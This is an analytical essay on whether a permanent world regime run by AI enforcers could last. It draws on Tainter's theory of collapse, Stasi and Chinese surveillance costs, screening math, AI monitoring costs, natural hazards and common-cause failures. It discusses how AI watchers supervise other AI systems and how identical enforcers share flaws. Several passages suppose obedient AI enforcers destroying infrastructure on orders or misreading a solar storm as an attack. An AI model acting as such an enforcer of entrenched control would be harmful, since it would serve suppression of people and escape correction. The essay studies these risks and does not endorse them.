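Rome's early conquests brought in more treasure and tribute than they cost. By the first century CE few rich neighbors were left to conquer, and the empire had to pay for its garrisons and officials mostly out of each year's harvest. In the interview *Fragile, impermanent things*, Tainter says that as the empire's troubles multiplied, particularly in the third century, the government grew and the army became larger and more complex. Peasants paid for this growth, which only maintained the status quo.

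Roman emperors who could not cover their costs put less silver in the coins. The denarius was almost pure silver under Augustus and only about half silver by the early third century. By 270 the coin that had largely replaced it was less than 5% silver. Diocletian, who ruled from 284 to 305, enlarged the army again and roughly doubled the number of provinces, each with its own governor and staff. The last emperor in Italy lost his throne in 476.

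The eastern half of the empire had the same laws and a similar army and tax system, but it lasted almost a thousand years longer. It was richer and easier to defend, which suggests that rising costs alone were not enough to bring down an empire. After losing Syria and Egypt in the seventh century, the eastern empire cut its soldiers' pay and simplified its administration. Tainter treats this as a rare case of a state that survived by becoming simpler. So a regime can cut its costs without falling, at least when it has no alternative.

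Historians have never agreed on why Rome fell. The Seneca Effect's *Peak civilization*, which favors Tainter's account, reports that they have proposed hundreds of explanations, from epidemics to lead poisoning. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018) models a society as a chain of energy stocks and links the results to Tainter's diminishing returns. This helps show that his mechanism could work, but not that it operated in Rome, and the paper describes the causes of collapse as unresolved.

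### A test on patents

Deborah Strumsky, José Lobo and Tainter looked for diminishing returns in modern research in *Complexity and the productivity of innovation* (2010), using data from the US patent office. Utah State University, Tainter's employer, says the database contains three million patents from the United States and abroad. In the mid-1970s, patent applications commonly came from one person or a small group. Since then, the average team has grown much larger and the number of patents per inventor has dropped steeply. Tainter concluded that, barring surprises, innovation is on the way to becoming either unproductive or unaffordable.

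According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), a newer study followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found, by contrast, that the average number of patents per unit of research input rose. It found no systematic decline after allowing for the amount of research. The two results are compatible because the earlier study counts people and the newer one counts research inputs.

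Both counts may be poor measures of innovation. Issues in Science and Technology's *Beyond Patents* notes that US productivity growth has slowed since 1970 while patents have multiplied. It also cites Anne-Marie Knott of Washington University, who found that corporate revenue per dollar of research spending fell by 65% in thirty years. Diminishing returns are therefore easier to find in economic results than in patents. A regime that stopped research would avoid these diminishing returns, but it would also give up inventions that might make its other work cheaper.

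### Whether the theory applies to a world government

Tainter had no independent measure of a society's complexity or of the benefits that complexity brought. Anyone who knows that a society collapsed can say that its returns on complexity must have fallen, which makes the theory hard to refute.

A second problem matters more for a regime run with AI. In excerpts from his book published by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, Tainter asks what benefits a population gets from its investment in complexity. People who get too little for their taxes stop supporting the state, evade its demands or welcome invaders. A regime with loyal AI enforcers could ignore whether its subjects thought they were getting enough. It would fall only if control came to require more resources than it could seize.

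A world government would lack one protection against collapse. Tainter argued in his book that a state surrounded by strong rivals does not collapse, in his sense of losing its complexity, because a neighbor takes it over when it weakens. Removing all rivals would end the danger of conquest, but it would also leave nobody to take over a weakening government.

### What East Germany spent on control

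East Germany had one of the most thorough systems of control in history. By 1988 its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had more than 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to BStU, the agency that then kept its files. In a population of 16.4 million, that was one full-time employee for every 180 people and, according to the Stasi Records Archive's *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS*, one informer for about every 90.

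The number of informers is disputed. The historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk put it at 109,000, or one for every 150 people, but he left out people who provided safe houses and a looser group of loyal citizens. Members of the German parliament asked the government about the discrepancy between estimates (Bundestag, 2013).

BStU's *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014) describes how archive researchers checked samples from two Stasi categories, safe houses (IMK) and loyal citizens (GMS). Of 502 usable safe-house files, 49% did not involve a recruited civilian, although missing and destroyed files may have distorted the sample. Of 144 loyal citizens in one district, 43 had also reported on people or events in their private lives. The researchers decided that neither category should be excluded entirely from informer counts. They also warned that the Stasi's statistics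 included many informers whose files had not been touched for long periods.

The size of the full-time staff is better established. In a volume of the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, the historian Jens Gieseke reports that it grew by 123% between 1968 and 1982, while the country's population shrank slightly. The department that tapped telephones grew by 271% and the one that managed the Stasi's own personnel by 406%, but the department responsible for churches, the state apparatus and the political underground grew by only 78%. Administration thus grew much faster than one of the main branches it served, as Tainter's theory would lead us to expect.

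But much of the Stasi's growth had a cause that would not exist under a world government. After East and West Germany recognized each other in the early 1970s, the Stasi had to watch new embassies, accredited journalists and a growing stream of Western visitors. The Stasi also did not bankrupt the country, as its full-time staff made up only about 1% of the workforce. The government had run up large foreign debts for other reasons, and it lost power in 1989 after Moscow made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue it.

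### What China spends

China's figures are less certain, because its published budget for "public security" includes ordinary policing, courts and prisons. In 2022 the newspaper Nikkei reported that this spending had reached 1.38 trillion yuan in 2020 (about $210 billion, or roughly $150 a person), 7% more than the defense budget. It had more than doubled in ten years.

China's economy grew about as fast as its public security spending, which took about 1.3% of output in 2010 and 1.4% in 2020. Governments in the European Union spend around 1.7% of output on police, courts, prisons and fire services. The categories differ, and China's budget leaves out some neighborhood staff who monitor residents. Even so, these figures don't show control taking a much larger share of China's output.

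China's surveillance still relies heavily on people. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei used local government documents to estimate that roughly 1% of the population act as informers. That is close to the official East German ratio, even though China has far better cameras and software.

### Watching the watchers

A secret police force is itself a danger to the ruler, so someone has to watch it. Those watchers need watching too, so the cost may seem to have no limit.

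East Germany watched its army much more closely than the rest of its population. According to Stasi-Mediathek, the department responsible for the army ran 22,585 informers in 1987 and covered nearly 300,000 soldiers and civilian employees. That is one informer for every 13 people, though not all the informers belonged to the army. If the Stasi had watched its own 280,000 staff and informers at the same rate, it would have needed about 21,500 people to watch them, 1,660 to watch those, then 127, 10 and finally one. Together they would have added only 8% to the total, because each level would have been about a thirteenth the size of the one below.

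In a chain of supervision, nobody watches the person at the end. In East Germany the ruling party was supposed to supervise the Stasi, but the party officials who dealt with it were themselves Stasi officers on special assignment. In 1986 the number of senior Stasi posts that the party's security department vetted fell from 94 to 37. In 1989 the head of the state planning commission asked for the Stasi's total staff and payroll. The Stasi's minister, Erich Mielke, objected, and two party secretaries dismissed the request. Erich Honecker, who led the country from 1971, later claimed that Mielke had told him the Stasi employed 35,000 people. Gieseke doubts this, but nobody outside the ministry seems to have been checking.

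AI would remove one of the main difficulties of this system, finding people to trust. The Stasi distrusted anyone who volunteered. Between 1968 and 1975 at least 1,409 people applied to work for it, and it hired 21. A regime could instead copy one tested AI enforcer as often as it liked. It would then depend on whoever had tested the original, and if the original had a hidden flaw, every watcher in the chain might share it.

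### The last few plotters

The tradeoff between accusing innocent people and missing real opponents also affects how hard it is to maintain control. Suppose a population of one billion includes 1,000 plotters, and an automatic screen flags 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 plotters and about a million innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand would be guilty.

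The regime could respond by making the screen more sensitive or by repeating it.

| Method | Plotters found | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 990 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| One more sensitive screen (99.9% of plotters, 1% of others) | 999 | 1 | 10,000,000 |
| Two independent screens, flagging people who fail both | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Three independent screens, flagging people who fail all three | 970 | 30 | 1 |

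If an officer needs 40 hours to clear or confirm each suspect, the single screen creates work for 20,000 officers a year, or about 20 for every plotter caught. The more sensitive screen finds nine more plotters but requires another 180,000 officers, or 20,000 for each extra plotter. This is an extreme form of Tainter's curve, since each extra plotter takes about a thousand times as many officers to find as the earlier ones.

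Even the more sensitive screen would need only 200,000 investigators in a state of a billion people, far fewer than the 5.5 million full-time secret police such a state would have at the Stasi's ratio. The false-alarm argument shows that perfect control is unattainable, but not that very good control would ruin a regime.

Repeated screening almost eliminates false alarms, but only if the screens make independent mistakes. They may all flag someone whose hobby is chemistry. If the second screen flagged 10% of the innocent people whom the first had flagged, 100,000 would still be flagged instead of 1,000. Using different kinds of evidence, such as purchases for one screen and travel for another, would reduce this overlap. Requiring several screens to flag someone also lets more plotters through.

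The danger a missed plotter poses depends on what he can do. To have at least even odds of lasting a million years, a regime that missed ten plotters every year would need each one to have no more than about a 1-in-14-million chance of bringing it down. A lone dissident with a pistol might well fall below that limit, but someone who could release an engineered plague or seize the regime's command systems might not.

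### What AI does to the price

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the fullest reply to the argument from cost in *AGI and Lock-in*. They consider an extreme case in which the regime assigns one human-level AI to watch each person at all times. Renting eight graphics processors cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and together they probably did at least as much computing as a human brain. At that price, watching one person for a year would cost almost $88,000, and watching today's eight billion people would cost more than $700 trillion, roughly six times the world's annual output.

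The authors expect the cost to fall a long way. They cite estimates that the price of computing has historically dropped between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. The cost would have to fall more than 600-fold to reach 1% of today's world output, which would take about 11 years at the faster rate and 36 at the slower one. They also expect AI to bring growth, which would make any given cost easier to pay. No one had enough processors in 2022 to run more than a few million such systems, so a regime would first have to build many more processors.

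Prices for AI work have since fallen faster than prices for hardware. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the system behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. The research group Epoch AI reported in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given score on a test was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. These figures are for a fixed level of ability, and the newest models cost much more and often use many more tokens on each task.

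Having a model read everything people say is already cheap at these prices. A person speaks about 16,000 words a day, or nearly 8 million tokens a year. Reading one person's speech for a year would have cost about $155 at the 2022 price and about 55 cents at the 2024 price. For a billion people, the 2024 price comes to about $550 million a year, less than half a percent of China's public security budget. This excludes the cost of microphones, transcription and storage, and a model of that quality would miss a great deal.

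Recent surveillance systems show that governments want this capability, but not how well it works. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for training a language model to flag politically sensitive posts. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had wanted help with a proposal for a system to compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. OpenAI could not say whether anyone had built the system.

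In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The unit's internal slogan was "a million calls an hour". Microsoft cut off some of its services to the unit the following month. A world government would have no outside supplier that could do this, but it could still misjudge the information it collected, as Israel did before Hamas attacked in October 2023. Palestinians in Gaza were among the most closely watched people in the world at the time. Israeli officers had obtained a copy of Hamas's attack plan more than a year earlier, but had judged the plan beyond its abilities.

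### How little a regime needs to prevent

*AGI and Lock-in* doubts that a dominant institution would need to watch everyone so closely. The institution could tolerate dissent as long as it stopped anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and perhaps from leaving for space. The paper points out that any civilization that wanted to survive would have to control such weapons, so this burden would not be unique to a permanent regime.

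A serious attempt to overthrow the institution would probably take many steps. Suppose a plan needs 20 actions that the regime could notice, each with only a 30% chance of being noticed. The plotters would get through all 20 unnoticed about once in 1,250 attempts, and the regime could learn from every attempt it noticed. It would therefore not need excellent screening, provided that nobody could threaten it in one or two steps. The paper's main stated uncertainty is cybersecurity, since a single hack might do worldwide damage to a highly centralized system.

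They also suggest that the cost curve could have the opposite shape to Tainter's. A society might have to pay large fixed costs to get safely through the arrival of AI, such as the cost of building a central body to enforce international agreements. After that, making the regime ten or a hundred times more stable could be cheap, though they allow that other factors might raise the cost of each further improvement. Nobody has evidence about the shape of the curve at such low levels of risk. The Stasi's growth between 1968 and 1982 fits Tainter's version, but AI would replace most of the labor that made the Stasi expensive.

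### What AI leaves expensive

AI lowers the cost of listening, reading, following people and checking suspects, which took up most of the secret police's time. It lowers physical costs less. Sensors and computers wear out, and a regime that replaced them every ten years would have to do so 100,000 times in a million years. It could afford this as long as its economy lasted, but it would have to keep its mines, factories and power stations working throughout. Tainter's point that complex systems need a continuing supply of energy would still hold.

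AI still cannot find an opponent who has done nothing suspicious. The Israeli case also suggests that a ruler with cheaper monitoring must still decide what to do with a warning. Software could have helped the officers search their intelligence, but they had already found the plan and dismissed it.

Cheaper AI would make it cheaper for a regime to watch people, whose number hardly changes, but it would probably also increase the number of AI systems the regime would have to watch. If the regime needed one AI watcher for each AI worker of similar ability, half of its AI would be watching the other half, whatever the price of AI. If one watcher could supervise 20 workers, about 5% of its AI would be watchers. The cost of controlling an automated society would therefore depend less on the price of AI than on how many systems one reliable watcher could supervise, which nobody yet knows.

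## Rare catastrophes and failures no one planned for

Cheap monitoring helps a regime only against dangers that someone has thought to monitor. Skeptics argue that other dangers will bring it down in the end:

1. Over a million years, a regime will suffer shocks it has not prepared for.
2. At least one of them will be severe enough to break its control.
3. The regime will not regain control afterwards.

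Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularized the term "black swan" for such shocks in *The Black Swan* (2007). He defines a black swan as an event that nothing in the past convincingly pointed to, that has an extreme impact, and that people afterwards explain as though they could have seen it coming. Whether an event qualifies depends on what the observer expects. In Taleb's example, a turkey that is fed every day grows more confident that people mean it well, and is most confident just before Thanksgiving. Its death is a black swan only to the turkey, because the butcher expected it.

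Only events that nobody has thought of are black swans in the full sense, and there can be no direct evidence about how often they happen. Most rare disasters don't meet this definition. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and engineers know that complicated control systems break down, even if they can't say when.

### Natural hazards over a million years

A disaster too rare for most people to see in their lifetimes can be nearly certain over a million years. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025), Nugent, Andersen and colleagues simulated the orbits of five million asteroids and comets at least 140 meters across, large enough to devastate a region. Three hit the Earth in 150 simulated years, which implies one impact every 11,000 years from the roughly 22,800 real objects of that size. One hit more or fewer would have changed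 the estimated rate by a third. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the same population, gives one impact every 19,000 to 24,000 years, and one every 570,000 to 660,000 years for objects over a kilometer across.

Estimates for volcanoes vary more. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites one estimate of 17,000 years between eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometers, and another of 1.1 million years. Flood basalts, lava flows that continue for hundreds of thousands of years, probably played a part in several mass extinctions. They begin only once every 20 to 30 million years, according to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025).

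| Hazard | Average interval in years | Expected number in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme solar particle event | about 1,500 | about 670 |
| Impact of an object over 140 m | 11,000 to 24,000 | 40 to 90 |
| Eruption of over 1,000 km³ | 17,000 to 1.1 million | 1 to 60 |
| Impact of an object over 1 km | 570,000 to 660,000 | 1 or 2 |
| Flood basalt | 20 to 30 million | 0.03 to 0.05 |

Extreme solar particle events, in which the Sun showers the Earth with fast-moving particles, are the most frequent hazard in the table and the most recently discovered. They were unknown until 2012, when researchers found a spike of radioactive carbon in the ring that a Japanese cedar had grown in 775. Vasilyev, Krivova and Usoskin (2026), in *Linking Solar Magnetism, Extreme Solar Particle Events and Stellar Superflares*, count seven events and two candidates in the past 15,000 years. People at the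 time noticed nothing, because the Earth's atmosphere and magnetic field protect the ground. Today such an event could destroy nearly all spacecraft at once, except perhaps those in low orbits near the equator. The magnetic field also weakens greatly several times in a million years, for a few thousand years at a time, so a long-lived regime would probably have to endure several of these events with much less protection.

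The Sun may also produce superflares, which release far more energy than any solar flare on record. Estimates for stars like the Sun range from one every 130 years to one every 6,000. *Sun-like stars produce superflares roughly once per century* (2024) gives the highest rate, for flares at least 17 times as energetic as the great solar storm of 1859. Astronomers disagree about whether the stars in these studies are similar enough to the Sun for the estimates to apply to it.

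### A limit on natural risk

A list of hazards leaves out those that nobody has discovered, as any list drawn up before 2012 would have left out extreme solar particle events. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoided this problem by reasoning from the fact that humans are still here. If the yearly risk of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, our species would have had only a one-in-a-million chance of surviving its first 200,000 years, so they practically rule out a risk that high. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that. The two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* lowers this second limit to 1 in 870,000. The limits cover every natural danger our ancestors faced, including those we have never heard of.

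One objection is that our long record might be luck, since only survivors can look back on their own survival. The team tested this with models in which a species needs time to develop science. If extinction were frequent, the few species that reached science would mostly have done so unusually fast, and so would have a short past, unlike ours. In their simplest model, this bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two. It could be severe only if science almost always took about 200,000 years to appear, which they find implausible.

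These figures are upper limits, not estimates. If the true risk were 1 in 870,000 a year, people would have about a 32% chance of escaping natural extinction for the next million years. Toby Ord's estimate of existential risk from nature, about 1 in 10,000 per century, gives 37%. Even a species that depends on harvests could therefore plausibly survive natural hazards for a million years.

But a regime can fall long before a species dies out. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also cite risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the limit does not account for how fragile modern civilization has become. For example, the extreme solar particle event of 775 was harmless, but a similar one would be very damaging now.

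### What a dispersed AI civilization could survive

Section 7 of *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a civilization run by AI would be much harder to destroy than ours. It could keep spare copies of everything in many places, and diseases would not infect its machines. A computer virus could in principle evolve without anyone writing it, but evolution needs copying errors, and error correction removes nearly all of them.

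Asteroids and eruptions do worldwide damage mainly by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight for years. Crops fail, and the animals and people that depend on them starve. AI systems could run on nuclear power or several years' stored energy until the dust settled. This would not work against an object big enough to melt the Earth's surface, but such objects are far rarer than ones the size of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

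The regime could also prevent asteroid impacts. Astronomers have found about 95% of near-Earth asteroids over a kilometer across, which has cut the chance of an unforeseen impact this century from about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 120,000. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid's moon about 150 meters wide and shortened its orbit by 33 minutes. The civilization could settle a few nearby star systems before the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable. The settlements could store the same goals, along with agreed rules for resolving differences between them.

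This reply is convincing for asteroids and volcanoes. It leaves out solar storms, though a regime could prepare for those by keeping spare satellites on the ground. It also addresses only whether equipment survives, and a regime has to keep control as well. Enforcers that spent five dark years guarding power stations might have little capacity left to watch anyone preparing to replace them.

### Accidents that safeguards cause

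A regime that protected itself this well would have built an enormous system to do so, and that system could fail in its own ways. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees and are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. He called such accidents normal because they result from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

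His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied cooling water stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve opened as designed to release pressure, then stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Their instruments suggested that the reactor held too much water, so they cut the emergency supply. Each fault was manageable on its own, but together they caused about half of the core to melt.

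Perrow concluded that safety devices add parts, and so add ways for parts to interact. In a regime meant to be permanent, resets, votes and supervisors might each work in tests and still fail together, for example if a supervisor mistook an emergency repair for disloyalty and reset the only enforcers who knew how to finish it. He also thought that no organization could manage both unforeseen interactions and tight coupling well, because the first requires people on the spot who are free to improvise and the second requires central command and strict procedure. A regime built for total control would naturally prefer central command.

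Other researchers have found organizations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents. In the 1980s a group at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and credited their safety to constant training, backup staff and a willingness to let junior people stop an operation. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can halt a landing. A dictator might not let his officers do this, but he could build AI enforcers that do. Perrow's argument is also weak on severity, because inevitable accidents threaten a regime only if some of them reach the whole system. The accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor but not the company that owned it, let alone the government.

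### Strong against the expected

In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle proposed that some failures reach the whole system because designs tuned to resist common shocks tend to become fragile to uncommon ones. They called this combination "robust, yet fragile". In their model of a forest, the owner knows where sparks usually land and cuts firebreaks there. Nearly all fires stay small, but a spark in an unlikely place can burn a huge area.

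Suppose a regime has 10 units of resources to spend against two kinds of shock, and the damage from a shock is 100 divided by the number of units spent against it. Shock A makes up 99% of all shocks and shock B the other 1%. Average damage is lowest when the regime spends about 9.1 units on A and 0.9 on B.

| Spending | Average damage while A is common | Average damage if B becomes the common one |
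|---|---|---|
| 9.1 on A, 0.9 on B | 12 | 109 |
| 5 on each | 20 | 20 |

The tuned defense is better as long as the world stays the same, but it does five times worse than the equal split if the odds reverse. Over a million years they might reverse many times. A firm or an army with rivals has to tune its defenses or lose to someone who does, but a regime with no rivals could accept the inefficiency of defending generously against every threat it could think of. It still could not prepare for a shock it had not thought of, except by keeping general reserves.

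### One update and 8.5 million machines

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike updated its software that protects Windows computers from hackers. The update required the software to check 21 pieces of information, but the software received only 20. When it tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then the update had crashed 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1% of those that run Windows. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix put direct losses at $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, not counting Microsoft.

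The CrowdStrike outage was a common-cause failure, in which one event disables many supposedly independent safeguards at once. A hospital's computers and an airline's were unrelated except that both ran the same security software. The software had deep access to each machine so that hackers couldn't switch it off, and that access meant a fault in the software could crash the machine. CrowdStrike automatically checked for bad updates, but the check was faulty too.

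AI enforcers that run identical software would be exposed to the same kind of failure, and a vote among them could not catch a flaw they all share. A regime that updated its enforcers monthly would make 12 million updates in a million years. Even if each update had only a one-in-a-million chance of disabling every enforcer for good, the regime would have about a 1 in 160,000 chance of avoiding such a failure for the whole period.

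CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages, so that a fault shows up on a few machines first. This works for faults that appear at once, but it would not have helped owners of one model of Microsoft's Zune music player, which froze worldwide on 31 December 2008 because its software mishandled the last day of a leap year. A regime could avoid bad updates by never updating, but its software might already contain a fault like the Zune's that appears only on a particular date.

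CrowdStrike reported that 97% of the affected software was working again within six days, which gives some support to those who think a regime could be made permanent. But many computers crashed each time they restarted, before they could download the correction, so technicians had to fix them by hand. A regime that had replaced its technicians with machines would need some of those machines to run different software from the rest.

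### A government that destroys itself

Hanson thinks a world government might end civilization deliberately or through bad judgment. In his Overcoming Bias post *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, he compares it to a person whose mood changes every month and who would die in any month when the mood turned suicidal. To live 83 years, this person needs a thousand safe months in a row. A universal government whose mood changed every second would need about 10^20 safe moods in a row to last a trillion years. In a divided world, other powers take over the place and resources of one that destroys itself, but under a single government nobody is left to do so.

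Readers of Overcoming Bias disagreed. One pointed out that governments slow their own changes of mood, since a new mood in America has to last for years before its supporters control Congress. Another argued that war between states is the main danger, and that a world government would remove it by disarming them. A third calculated that a world government with the same yearly suicide rate as a person, about 13 in 100,000, would have a 26% chance of lasting 10,000 years and less than a 1 in 10^58 chance of lasting a million, though nobody has shown that the rate for people applies to governments.

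In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own factories, railways and bridges. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, worked to prevent it, and many officers and officials did not carry out the order. Obedient AI enforcers would have carried it out, so the regime that the permanence thesis describes is more exposed to such orders than its predecessors were, at least if its enforcers take new orders from a living ruler. Enforcers that follow only stored goals could refuse, but an error in those goals could be just as destructive.

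Hanson's more recent worry is the opposite, that a world government might be too competent to fall. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that a catastrophe from which no new civilization ever arises is "quite hard to achieve", and that even a full-scale nuclear war today would not cause one. He now thinks the biggest obstacle to settling other stars is a world government that becomes steadily more entrenched until it is in effect immortal.

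### Events nobody has thought of

Even if a regime dealt with every danger on its list, a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of being destroyed by something else would leave it about a 0.005% chance of lasting a million years. Skeptics can add that planning could not lower the yearly chance, because nobody can plan for an event that nobody has imagined.

One objection is that nobody can estimate such a rate. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins list three obstacles to estimating the risk of human extinction: some events are extremely rare, some have no precedent, and some come from several dangers acting together. An unimagined event may present all three. The answer also depends on the rate chosen. The regime would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years at a rate of 1 in a million a year, and a 90% chance at 1 in 10 million. The skeptic has no evidence for choosing the higher rate over the lower one.

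Defenders of permanence could point to the estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the yearly chance of human extinction from natural causes, including unknown ones, is probably well below 1 in 100,000. Asteroid research also suggests that few natural dangers on this scale remain undiscovered. Nugent and colleagues note that estimates of how often asteroids hit the Earth have stayed broadly similar since the 1950s, although astronomers have discovered thousands more of them. The undiscovered ones are therefore probably much like those we know, except perhaps for objects from other star systems, the first of which astronomers found in 2017.

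But the limit applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or lessened over human history. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think that technologies not yet developed may be the greatest direct threat to human survival. A regime that halted invention would reduce that threat, but the technology enforcing its rules would still have almost no track record.

Some surprises would come from familiar dangers combining in unfamiliar ways. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention that a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. AI enforcers that suddenly lost every satellite to a solar storm might also mistake it for an attack, and there would be no foreign government to correct them.

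### Whether disasters end regimes or strengthen them

In the second and third premises, the skeptic assumes that a severe shock is bad for whoever is in power, as it was in Ethiopia. A famine that began in 1972 killed tens of thousands of people, and the government of Emperor Haile Selassie tried to hide it. In early 1974 soldiers mutinied over pay and conditions, and strikes followed. That September a group of officers showed a film about the famine on national television and deposed the emperor the next day. They then set up a dictatorship that killed far more opponents than he had.

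In the Dominican Republic, a disaster had the opposite effect. Rafael Trujillo, the head of the army, became president in August 1930 after a violent and fraudulent election. Less than three weeks later, a hurricane destroyed much of the capital and killed thousands of people. Congress gave him emergency powers, which he used to tighten his hold on the country. In 1936 he renamed the rebuilt city Ciudad Trujillo. He ruled until gunmen killed him in 1961.

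Unlike Haile Selassie, Trujillo still had the loyalty of his soldiers, and a regime with loyal AI enforcers would be in the same position after any disaster that hurt people more than machines. Famine, plague or a darkened sky would weaken its subjects and leave its police intact. The danger to such a regime would come from disasters that hurt machines more than people, such as a faulty update or a violent solar storm.

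Even then the regime might come back. The Bourbons returned to the French throne in 1814, more than twenty years after the revolution abolished the monarchy, but they needed foreign armies to do it. If copies of an AI regime's enforcers and founding goals survived in a vault, anyone who found them and wanted power could restart the regime.
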